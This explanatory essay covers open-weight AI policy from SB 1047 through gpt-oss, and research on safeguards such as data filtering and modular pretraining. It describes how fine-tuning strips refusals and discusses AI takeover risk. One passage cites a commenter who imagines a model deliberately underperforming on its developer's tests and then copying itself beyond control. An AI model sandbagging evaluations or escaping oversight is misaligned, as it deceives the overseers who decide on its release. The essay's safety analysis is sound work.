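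Opponents still had grounds for concern about models between these cases. "Unreasonable risk" is a matter of judgement, and a court might not have ruled on it until after a disaster. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, or 10 million and 30 million dollars for a 100-million-dollar model. The state could also seek damages. A company that earns little from giving a model away might decide not to risk even a small chance of such a lawsuit. The bill could therefore have discouraged some harmless releases without banning them, though nobody knows how many.

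The bill also had its own marginal-risk test. Critical harm did not include harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources "other than a covered model or covered model derivative". Where the danger came from information, a developer could therefore have cited a textbook or a website in its defence, but not a rival's covered model. Under NTIA's third condition, by contrast, each future release would be compared with the open-weight models that came before it.

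### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill's thresholds were based on cost and computing power rather than actual risk. He thought a focus on the largest models might give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Legal Dive reported that he was open to a law for California alone but wanted it to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

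None of these reasons was specifically about open weights. Newsom was right that size is a crude measure of danger. NTIA had noted that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests. But this is a better reason to add rules for dangerous small models than to have no rules for large ones, and rules for small models would probably have affected many more open-weight developers. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued against regulating by use, because if developers build a dangerous system without precautions, the state cannot enforce limits on what people then do with it. That is especially true of downloaded weights. Wiener complained that the companies now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

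On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but reserved its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report on their assessments of that risk when they release a new model. The law also kept versions of SB 1047's incident reporting and its protection for employees who raise concerns.

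SB 53 dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, along with the shutdown duty, the annual outside audits and the checks that data centres would have had to make on their customers. Fines can reach a million dollars for each violation. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model, so a large open-weight developer has to disclose its risk assessment, but the law does not stop it from publishing the weights even if the assessment is alarming.

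The new law kept SB 1047's approach to marginal risk but made it slightly stricter. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot leave a danger out of its assessment on the ground that another developer's open-weight model already provides the same information.

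## DeepSeek R1 and why many safety advocates stopped campaigning

In 2024 NTIA noted that American limits on publishing weights might achieve little if developers in other countries kept publishing. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which it claimed matched OpenAI's closed model o1 at mathematics, coding and reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, allowed anyone to train other models on its answers, and published six smaller models that it had trained that way (DeepSeek, 2025). Over the next nineteen months Ryan Greenblatt and Scott Alexander, who both worry about AI takeover, explained why they would not campaign against such releases, although they expected open models to do serious harm.

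### A strong model from outside American law

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights and described much of its method in a technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An early version called R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question in subjects such as mathematics and programming. A program checked them against the known result or a set of tests, and training made the model more likely to write answers that scored above the average of the 16. R1-Zero's score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, although it had no worked solutions to copy. Bostrom had worried about this kind of openness in 2016, because a published method helps rivals who can afford to train their own models.

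DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, about level with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as much better when the model ran with the company's "risk control system". Anyone can run a downloaded copy without that system, so only the moderate rating applies to downloaded copies. DeepSeek acknowledged that users could also fine-tune away the model's own protections. It warned that if R1 was jailbroken, its better reasoning would make any dangerous plans it wrote more workable.

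SB 1047 would not have covered R1 even if DeepSeek had been a Californian company. R1's base model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the bill's threshold. The later reinforcement learning probably added only a few per cent. Supporters of limits therefore had two problems: a strong model could come from a country whose developers American legislators did not control, and its training could use far less computation than the threshold in their best-known bill.

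Some people concluded that limits were hopeless. *Open-Source AI Undermines Traditional AI Safety Approach*, a LessWrong post from soon after R1's release, called open source an "unstoppable trend" and urged the field to rethink its strategy. The trend was strong, and Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* traces much of the growth in open models during 2025 to R1. But the trend depended partly on policy. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found that Chinese government support had played a substantial role in the country's open-weight models and might not continue. One government could not stop the releases alone, but two acting together might be able to.

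### OpenAI and the White House

Eleven days after R1 came out, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI would consider publishing model weights. Altman answered that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. The remark made headlines such as Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). But in his full answer, reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman also said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the matter was not the company's highest priority.

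Altman's reasons seem to have been mostly commercial. Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI* reports that in the same session he predicted OpenAI would keep "less of a lead" than in earlier years. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) in April that business customers wanted the flexibility of open models, and that a shrinking lead made an entirely closed approach harder to justify. These reasons don't show that publishing weights had become safer. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured a new agency to regulate AI, but people who wanted limits on release could now expect less help from him.

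The federal government went further with its *2025 AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published on 23 July 2025. The plan praised open models for their value to start-ups, academics, and businesses and public bodies with sensitive data. It left the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer", but committed officials to creating a supportive environment for open models. A year earlier, NTIA had proposed watching for signs that restrictions might be needed. The plan gave it the job of helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

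The administration also had a strategic reason to support open models. It wanted leading ones to be "founded on American values" because businesses and researchers worldwide might standardise on whichever models were available. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected, since some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared. R1 had made it easier to argue that if people were going to build on somebody's open model, the American government should prefer that it be American. The plan also addressed AI's risks, calling for research on controlling AI systems and better ways of testing them. But after July 2025, anyone seeking federal restrictions on open weights had to persuade the government to reverse a stated policy.

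### 100,000 deaths a year

In June 2025, between the releases of R1 and the Action Plan, Greenblatt posted *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025), the most explicit argument from inside AI safety for not opposing open-weight releases. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 precautions, and Greenblatt asked whether it would be bad to publish the weights of a model that really could help amateurs make biological weapons.

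He expected such models to kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with a world in which no developer publishes such weights and closed models have good safeguards. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thought the models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%".

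Those numbers are not quite consistent. An extra 0.1 per cent annual chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an extra chance of about 0.33 per cent, or one additional pandemic every 300 years. Greenblatt may have meant "somewhat more" loosely, or he may have counted smaller attacks and a few pandemics much worse than COVID. He stressed that the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, enormous events account for much of the total. The threefold gap is small compared with his uncertainty about how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

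Nobody could check the estimate in detail. When Vasco Grilo asked in the comments on a copy of the post whether there was a model behind it, Greenblatt said he knew of some based on expert surveys but believed they were not yet public. Grilo compared the estimate with deaths from epidemics and pandemics, which killed an average of 0.0287 per cent of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023. At the 2025 population, that rate would mean 2.36 million deaths a year, which Greenblatt's figure would increase by about 4 per cent.

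Greenblatt thought the ordinary benefits of publishing would not justify the deaths. If each life lost costs 1 to 10 million dollars, including the wider economic damage of a pandemic, 100,000 deaths cost 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars a year. To offset that, open release would have to make the world economy about 0.1 to 1 per cent larger than if the same model were available only as a service, which he doubted. His argument for tolerating release is based entirely on a larger danger.

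That danger is AI takeover, which he thought was roughly 30 per cent likely. He thought open weights reduce the risk by helping researchers outside the companies make AI safer and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. 100,000 people are 0.00125 per cent of the world's 8 billion. So if a takeover would kill everyone, a year of open release saves more lives than it takes once it lowers the chance of takeover by more than 0.00125 percentage points. Using Greenblatt's estimate of 30 per cent, release would need to reduce the risk by only one part in 24,000.

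No experiment could detect an effect that small, so the calculation depends almost entirely on whether release makes takeover more or less likely. If release raised the chance of takeover by 0.00125 points instead, the expected deaths would double. Even a tenfold error in the bioweapons estimate would move the break-even point only to 0.0125 points. Greenblatt gave reasons for thinking release helps, but said he would not fully justify that judgement because it depends on difficult quantitative questions. Someone who thinks open models make dangerous AI arrive sooner can accept every other number in his post and reach the opposite conclusion.

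His argument also depends on his high estimate of takeover risk. For someone who puts the risk at 0.01 per cent, open release would have to remove an eighth of it each year to justify the deaths, which is hardly plausible. So the argument can persuade only people who are very worried about takeover.

Greenblatt was uncomfortable with the conclusion. He described release at this level as "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a later risk, and said he would not advocate it. He also thought a company would be acting aggressively if it published such a model without a decision by an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly.

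### Does publishing the largest models help safety research?

Safety researchers can do several things with downloaded weights that an ordinary customer of a closed service cannot. They can train the model however they like, including to misbehave, and then test whether a proposed safeguard detects the misbehavior. They can also study a version that doesn't refuse requests, or record the model's internal activity as it runs. Greenblatt thought open weights would help both safety research and research on making AI more capable, but he expected safety research to benefit somewhat more.

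A commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that safety researchers had barely used the full R1 or the large model it was built on. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of R1 and QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model. Another participant replied that people did use 70-billion-parameter Llama models and would probably move to larger ones, and that models of that size could come close to the frontier.

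This is a serious problem for the argument, because a developer can publish a small model and keep the large one. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train its six smaller models, which it could have done without publishing R1. Small models will also become dangerous later than large ones. The commenter thought developers could more easily leave virology, or even all biology, out of small models' training, because customers who need that knowledge mostly choose a large model. Some safety problems may appear only in the most capable systems, so small models cannot fully replace large ones for safety research. But Greenblatt himself said the benefit of open weights would be substantially lower if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

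The benefit from public awareness is harder to assess. People may take AI risk more seriously when they can run a strong model themselves, or they may conclude that a model on their own laptop cannot be very dangerous. Greenblatt did not estimate this effect separately, although much of his case depends on it.

Releasing weights also gives more people and governments access to strong models. One commenter cited North Korea, which probably could not train a frontier model from scratch but might fine-tune one for several dangerous purposes. Another imagined a capable model that deliberately does badly on its developer's tests, gets released, and then copies itself beyond anyone's control. A third concern was that pandemics make societies more reactive, so a wave of bioterrorism could damage decision-making just when governments most need to handle AI well. Even a small chance of any of these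 effects could outweigh a small gain from research, because the break-even point is as low for harms as for benefits.

### What would change Greenblatt's mind

Greenblatt's tolerance applied to a particular level of danger. He expected publishing weights to become a mistake once models could do either of two things:

- speed up AI research significantly, perhaps making progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast;
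- copy themselves, obtain resources and adapt without human help.

He was less certain about models that can speed up the development of new biological weapons, but thought releasing them would probably be bad too. He also opposed any release that revealed important methods the leading developers did not already have. R1 shows why that test is hard to apply, because DeepSeek published a valuable method and outsiders could not easily tell how much of it OpenAI, Anthropic or Google already knew. But he might come to favour releasing very capable models if researchers had basically solved the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

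Meanwhile he wanted easier precautions. Developers could remove virology from the training data. He guessed this might cut the risk to a half or a third, even though a terrorist could train some of the knowledge back in. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA could check their orders and customers much more strictly, which he thought might eliminate most of the risk from amateurs. He still called it unacceptable for a developer to publish a model without testing it properly for these dangers.

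### The political cost

Greenblatt advised people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against open models that could help amateurs make bioweapons. By campaigning he meant lobbying, writing opinion pieces or organising laboratory staff. He did not object to people saying they thought a release was too dangerous. He also encouraged them to press companies to keep existing safety promises, including any promise not to publish weights above a certain threshold.

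Greenblatt opposed campaigning against release partly because he thought release probably did more good than harm. He also thought that open models are popular with important groups, and that fighting their supporters would use up influence safety advocates need elsewhere. Some people had defended an early campaign as a way to set a precedent before more dangerous models arrived. Greenblatt was not persuaded, because campaigners would be fighting hard for a demand they only half believed in and might win something of little value. He also doubted that a later campaign would be necessary, because he guessed that large companies and governments would probably not want to publish models above his thresholds.

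Speaking up early is also useful even when it fails to stop a release. A commenter on the post thought some people should call such releases a terrible idea in advance, so that they would have credibility if things went wrong. But a false alarm, like the one over GPT-2, can damage credibility, so this works best for people who say exactly which harm they expect and when.

Safety advocates may not have preserved much influence by staying silent about open weights. In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz described opponents who treat any bill on catastrophic risk as an attempt at "killing open source", even when it puts strong requirements on closed developers and no restrictions on open ones. If he is right, safety advocates face much of the political opposition whenever they propose a law, whether or not they mention open weights. SB 1047 had a similar reception. The political argument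 is therefore a good reason not to make open weights the centre of a campaign, but a weaker one for saying nothing about them.

### Alexander's case for waiting

Alexander made a different case for neutrality in August 2026, the month after many large technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights. On Astral Codex Ten, he predicted that publishing the weights of ever stronger models would be unsustainable. But he did not want safety advocates to use up their influence seeking a ban, because he expected governments to act without them.

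He based this on how democracies respond to threats. People resent even the smallest precautions before a disaster, then demand drastic action after the first sign of one. Advocates should therefore push for early measures only where waiting for that first sign would be fatal. AI takeover meets this condition because a sufficiently intelligent system would hide its intentions until it could win. Criminal hacking does not, because although hackers with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, the government would step in long before the internet collapsed.

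Alexander thought the same was probably true of bioterrorism. On Wikipedia's list, the median attack by a non-state group killed no one. He argued that AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times more effective, so an anthrax campaign that would have killed one person would kill two. He expected the government to panic at that point and ban everything. He was also less afraid than many of takeover by open models specifically. He estimated that the best closed models were about six months ahead, so if their developers had learned to control them, society would have stronger AI on its side and some time to prepare.

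Another of Alexander's reasons for giving open weights a chance was that people who own a copy of an AI can use it without a company's permission, which could matter a great deal if AI becomes central to economic life. Howard had a similar fear of concentrated power in 2023, but Alexander also expected the experiment to fail.

A ban imposed after the first disaster can't recall models that have already been published. If investigators took three months to discover that a killer had used a downloaded model, and the government took another six to ban further releases, people would still have copies of every model published before the ban. These would include nine months of models better than any the killer could have used. The ban would limit the danger only to the level of the best model already published, which is higher than the level that prompted the ban.

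Whether that is tolerable depends on how the danger grows. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If effectiveness doubled every three months, a nine-month delay would turn two deaths into sixteen, which is terrible but far from a catastrophe. If the danger grows this smoothly, Alexander's argument still holds. It also holds fairly well for hacking, because defenders can fix the weaknesses an old model can find, which makes that model less useful over time.

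The argument is much weaker for contagious diseases. Anthrax barely spreads from person to person, so an attacker with slightly better anthrax kills slightly more people. An attacker who succeeds in making a pandemic virus may kill millions on the first attempt, with no smaller attack to serve as a warning. Nearly all of Greenblatt's expected deaths come from cases like that, which a median of zero doesn't reflect. Alexander acknowledged that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempt between the mild stage and the extreme one. But he argued that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking would alarm the public anyway. Both claims are plausible, but a response to hacking would have to come early enough, and go far enough, to stop the release of models that are dangerous in biology.

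He also assumed that the government would learn what had happened and could act on it. But investigators might never find out that an attacker had used a downloaded model. And after R1, a US ban would not stop a company in Hangzhou from publishing its next model, unless the disaster had also frightened the Chinese government.

Smaller harms have not yet produced the reaction Alexander predicts. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image generators considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images of real people. Casper reported in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (November 2025) that open models had become the "tool of choice" for people making images of child sexual abuse, because they work offline with little chance of moderation. Between those dates, the American government adopted a policy of encouraging open models. A harm may need to be sudden and spectacular to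 have the effect Alexander expects. If so, many people could suffer from a slower harm without it leading to a ban.

### Who went quiet

Alexander wrote that most AI safety organisations had "remained quietly neutral" on open weights. He knew of none that made opposition central to its work, though a few had proposed policies that might end open weights, which they regarded as an unwelcome side effect. Alexander knows the field well, so his account is useful evidence, but he did not name the neutral organisations, said he was not fully up to date, and asked readers to tell him about exceptions. He was describing the general mood, so his account cannot establish that any particular organisation changed its position.

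An organisation that stayed neutral also never had a campaign to stop. The 2023 protesters outside Meta's office objected to publishing weights at all, while the best-known policy papers of that year proposed rules for future models. SB 1047, whose sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, would have prevented some releases as part of a much broader set of duties. The retreat from that position began before R1, when Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and SB 53 did not revive the ban on unreasonably risky releases. For people who had opposed release by supporting SB 1047, the veto could have ended the campaign without any change of mind.

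Greenblatt's post of June 2025 is better evidence of a deliberate choice, because in it he advised people concerned about AI takeover not to make certain demands. But this was one researcher's advice, and several people who replied disagreed. Alexander published his argument too late to explain anyone's silence in 2025, although he may have described reasons that others already had.

Casper, who researches safeguards at MIT, instead concentrated on how to make open models harder to misuse. He subtitled his November 2025 talk "Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable". People who share this view no longer campaign for limits, so they may seem to have dropped the issue even while they work on its hardest technical problem.

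Others kept arguing for limits. The think tank CFG published the first version of *Beyond the Binary*, dated 30 July 2025, a week after the Action Plan. It argued that developers should choose which models to publish according to their risks, so that present decisions would not rule out safe openness later. CFG also complained, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, that release still depended on each developer's judgement, with no shared standards. In 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz more bluntly titled a section of his *AI #176 Part 2* "Open Weight Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This".

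## gpt-oss and the search for safeguards that survive a download

Mowshowitz's claim that nothing can fix open-weight models is partly a prediction about engineering. If a safeguard could survive the download, a developer could publish a capable model that still would not help with the worst crimes. Trained refusals do not survive, because anyone with the weights can remove them cheaply. In August 2025 OpenAI therefore measured what its new open-weight model could do after a skilled attacker had altered it. The same month, researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute reported on models that had never learned the dangerous material.

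### Testing what an attacker would make

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre chip, while the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. The larger model came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models, on standard tests of reasoning and coding.

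Developers had usually estimated the danger of an open release by counting how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests the version the developer releases, while a determined attacker would use an altered one. For example, the released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the OpenAI team fine-tuned it, the model beat the human experts, who scored about 20 per cent.

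The team imagined an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but not the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They took the attacker's role themselves, using OpenAI's best training methods. They made one version that almost never refused, one trained further on biology with access to a web browser, and one trained on hacking puzzles. They published none of these versions.

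OpenAI's researchers wanted to know whether an attacker could push gpt-oss to the "High" level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. The researchers also wanted to know whether gpt-oss was much more capable than the open-weight models people could already download. To assess the High level, they compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model, because the company had already judged o3 to be below High.

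| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Worse | Clearly better |
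| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Breaking into simulated networks | Both failed every time without hints | Not compared |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model had not reached the High level in biology or hacking. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a little biological risk but would not substantially advance what open models could do. These findings contributed to the decision to publish.

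They also warned against relying on that second comparison alone, since small additions can accumulate. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by also checking whether the model had crossed a fixed level of danger.

### How much the gpt-oss result can support

The conclusion that gpt-oss was below High depended heavily on the test of finding errors in laboratory instructions. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except this one. At METR's urging, OpenAI checked the test again and corrected an earlier version that had overestimated performance. It also gave the attacker's model extra practice at finding such errors, but the model still did worse than the experts.

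METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent. The sixth was to set clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose them or its reasoning. Outsiders can therefore examine the scores but cannot check whether OpenAI drew the right conclusion from them.

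The review was narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and nobody asked METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR noted that the exercise left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. The exercise also did not cover the possibility that a biology start-up would retrain the model heavily for legitimate reasons and then publish the result.

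OpenAI's simulated attacker was probably better than most real ones in 2025, but not the best possible. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they did not try training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. More importantly, they tested one company's methods at one time. The gpt-oss weights will stay the same while public fine-tuning methods improve, so a test from August 2025 can't show what someone will be able to do with the model in 2028.

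The comparison with other open models also changes as developers release new ones. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But a developer who repeats the comparison in late 2026 can use Kimi K3 instead of Kimi K2, and a much more capable model may then count as adding little.

Worst-case testing is valuable because it can show that a model is too dangerous to publish, but it doesn't make the model safer. Wallace and colleagues expected that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High capability. Developers who wanted to keep publishing safely would then probably need new kinds of protection.

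### Suppressing knowledge or leaving it out

Most earlier attempts at a lasting safeguard started with a model that had already learned dangerous material from its training data. The developer then trained it further to refuse questions about that material or to answer them incoherently. This changes how the model behaves, but much of the knowledge seems to remain in the weights, and a little more training can bring it back.

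In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues tried to make suppression last longer by simulating attacks during training so that the model would learn to withstand them. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues tested defences of this kind in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found them weaker than their developers had reported. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left Tamirisa's method out of its comparison, citing findings by Qi's team and another group that the method struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

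Other methods had the same problem. Casper and colleagues report that designers of defences often claim resistance to thousands of hostile training examples, but that when other researchers attack these defences, even the best fail after several hundred steps of fine-tuning. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. Casper, who has worked on such defences himself, said in November 2025 that this research "hasn't been going so well".

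O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning the material in the first place. They filtered the training data as follows:

1. They used a language model to draw up a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on biology with possible links to weapons.
2. A simple program searched all the training data for these terms. More than 90 per cent of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight through.
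3. A small AI classifier read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The team dropped those that scored above a set level.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left.

Running the classifier took less than one per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. The team also tried a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more suspicious terms. It removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training data, many of them harmless.

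The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, then tested them on harmless questions used as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. In the original set of questions, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored the models on each answer separately, without showing them the other options. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance.

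The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. The models resisted substantially throughout, lasting more than ten times longer than models with the earlier defences. The difference between filtering and suppression was even clearer in a milder test, when the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary text from Wikipedia. Suppressed knowledge soon came back, but the filtered models' scores did not change because they had very little to recover.

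O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability in tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology. This is encouraging, but the models were small, and the team had not turned them into chatbots or tried to make them competitive. Such tests might also miss a loss that matters to a working scientist. The team attacked its own models, and acknowledged that a different attack might well do better. The history of earlier defences is a good reason to take that possibility seriously.

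OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved several other collections of biological text. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained without the halving, and found gpt-oss no worse at biology than they would have expected without it. Halving the training text on a subject evidently does not remove a model's knowledge of it. Companies rarely publish what they remove, so it is hard to say more. A researcher told Fortune (2025) that the large developers could certainly filter their data thoroughly, but were "incredibly secretive" about whether they did.

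Ten thousand steps is also a small obstacle in absolute terms. Anyone who can run a hundred steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands more, and Casper and colleagues estimate such an attack may cost only tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues hope the harder part will be finding the right text to train on. The stand-in material and its questions cost more than 200,000 dollars to produce, and a collection of dangerous material might require much rarer expertise. These requirements would probably stop an amateur working alone. But one expert could do the work and post the retrained model for everyone, as people already do with models whose refusals have been removed.

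### When the prompt supplies the answer

Filtering failed in a simpler case, when the prompt contained the information the model needed. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and included the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well, although they had never learned the subject.

Circuit breaking, an older suppression method, did help here. It disrupts the model's internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up, so the model got these questions wrong even when given text containing the answer. But an attacker can remove circuit breaking by fine-tuning. When the team fine-tuned the models and also supplied the text, every combination of defences failed.

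This matters less if the user could have read the text without help. O'Brien and colleagues make that point about models with a search tool, since a person can usually use the same tool directly. Their argument is good for a single fact but less convincing for a long project, where a model might read dozens of papers faster than a novice could and explain how they fit together.

However, the test gave the model the right summary, while a real user would first have to find the right paper. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than other people at searching the web for answers in their field, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks knowledge of a subject would still be less useful than one that has it, even with a browser. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

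### Biology and hacking

Filtering suits biology because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. It works poorly against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or agreeing to harmful requests, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because those tendencies don't depend on rare facts.

Hacking draws on facts too, but much of it is ordinary programming skill. Programmers pay for models that can read unfamiliar code, work out why it fails and keep trying until it works, and such a model has most of what it needs to find a security hole. Casper and colleagues therefore leave open whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also harming defensive security work.

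In OpenAI's experiments with gpt-oss, extra training on hacking puzzles barely improved the model, and browsing turned up something useful only 4 per cent of the time. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches, faults that have little to do with security. A developer who corrected them to build a better programming assistant would probably also make the model better at hacking, even without training it on any documents about hacking.

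Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro supports the same conclusion. Removing cybersecurity data only modestly reduced the model's ability to solve hard security problems. Filtering may therefore help most against amateurs with biological weapons, the danger behind Greenblatt's estimate of deaths, and much less against hacking, the ability that government testers have mostly examined in open-weight models.

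### Knowledge in removable modules

Filtering also has a commercial cost. A developer that removes virology from its training data must train a second model if it wants to sell one with virology knowledge to a vaccine laboratory, and training a second leading model is extremely expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at the research company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic, proposed a way to avoid this cost in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (8 July 2026).

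Before training begins, they add modules, which are small groups of extra weights, throughout the model, with one module for each sensitive subject. The model learns from general documents mostly as usual. When it reads a document labelled as virology, it can use its general knowledge to predict the text, but it stores most or all of what it learns in the virology module. The developer can later delete that module, which removes most of the virology knowledge. With four modules, a single training run allows 16 combinations of kept and deleted modules.

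This could let a careful open-weight developer publish a copy of the model without the virology module and still offer the complete model to vetted laboratories through a monitored service. Someone who downloaded the published copy could not simply switch the module back on, because the copy would not contain the module's weights.

The researchers tested the method on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Deleting the modules worked nearly as well as filtering the material out of the training data, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. The filtered and modular models both resisted hostile fine-tuning well, while a model that had been made to unlearn the material recovered nearly all of it. These results, from a different group, give some support to O'Brien's findings.

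The modular method did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data. A filter lets an unlabelled virology paper into the general training data, where it can affect the whole model. Roland and colleagues instead kept every module active for unlabelled text, and the relevant module still absorbed much of the knowledge. This tolerance for missing labels may be the method's most useful property, since nobody can label trillions of words perfectly.

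They repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. To compare models of different sizes, they measured how much of its training an ordinary model of the same size needed to predict the text as well as the model with a deleted module. On this measure, deleting a module set larger models back further, but they still knew more about the deleted subject than smaller models did. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to publish needs to know how much dangerous help it can give, so the knowledge that remains matters more than the relative loss.

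The largest of these models was also more than 500 times smaller than Kimi K3. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. A model that gets worse at predicting articles on cybersecurity may still be able to break into a computer. Anthropic also acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be impossible to separate from general knowledge. In July 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei mentioned the research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer, but he wanted testing before release to determine whether it worked.

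### Sixteen open problems

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues published a list of 16 technical problems that researchers would need to work on to manage the risks of open-weight models. They grouped the problems by the stage at which a developer or researcher would deal with them.

| Stage | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Learning which harms filtering can prevent; filtering well across languages, media and model sizes; finding out whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data |
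| Training for resistance | Making models forget in a way that lasts; giving them false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; stopping them from using harmful information that someone supplies |
| Testing altered models | Agreeing on common tests; choosing which alterations to test besides fine-tuning; finding the most informative attacks without trying them all; testing thousands of models |
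| Releasing in stages | Protecting the private part of a model that runs partly on the user's machine; making such split models fast and cheap enough; learning whether special hardware or encryption can help |
| Tracing copies | Marking models so that the mark survives alteration; working out which model came from which; proving how a developer trained a model |

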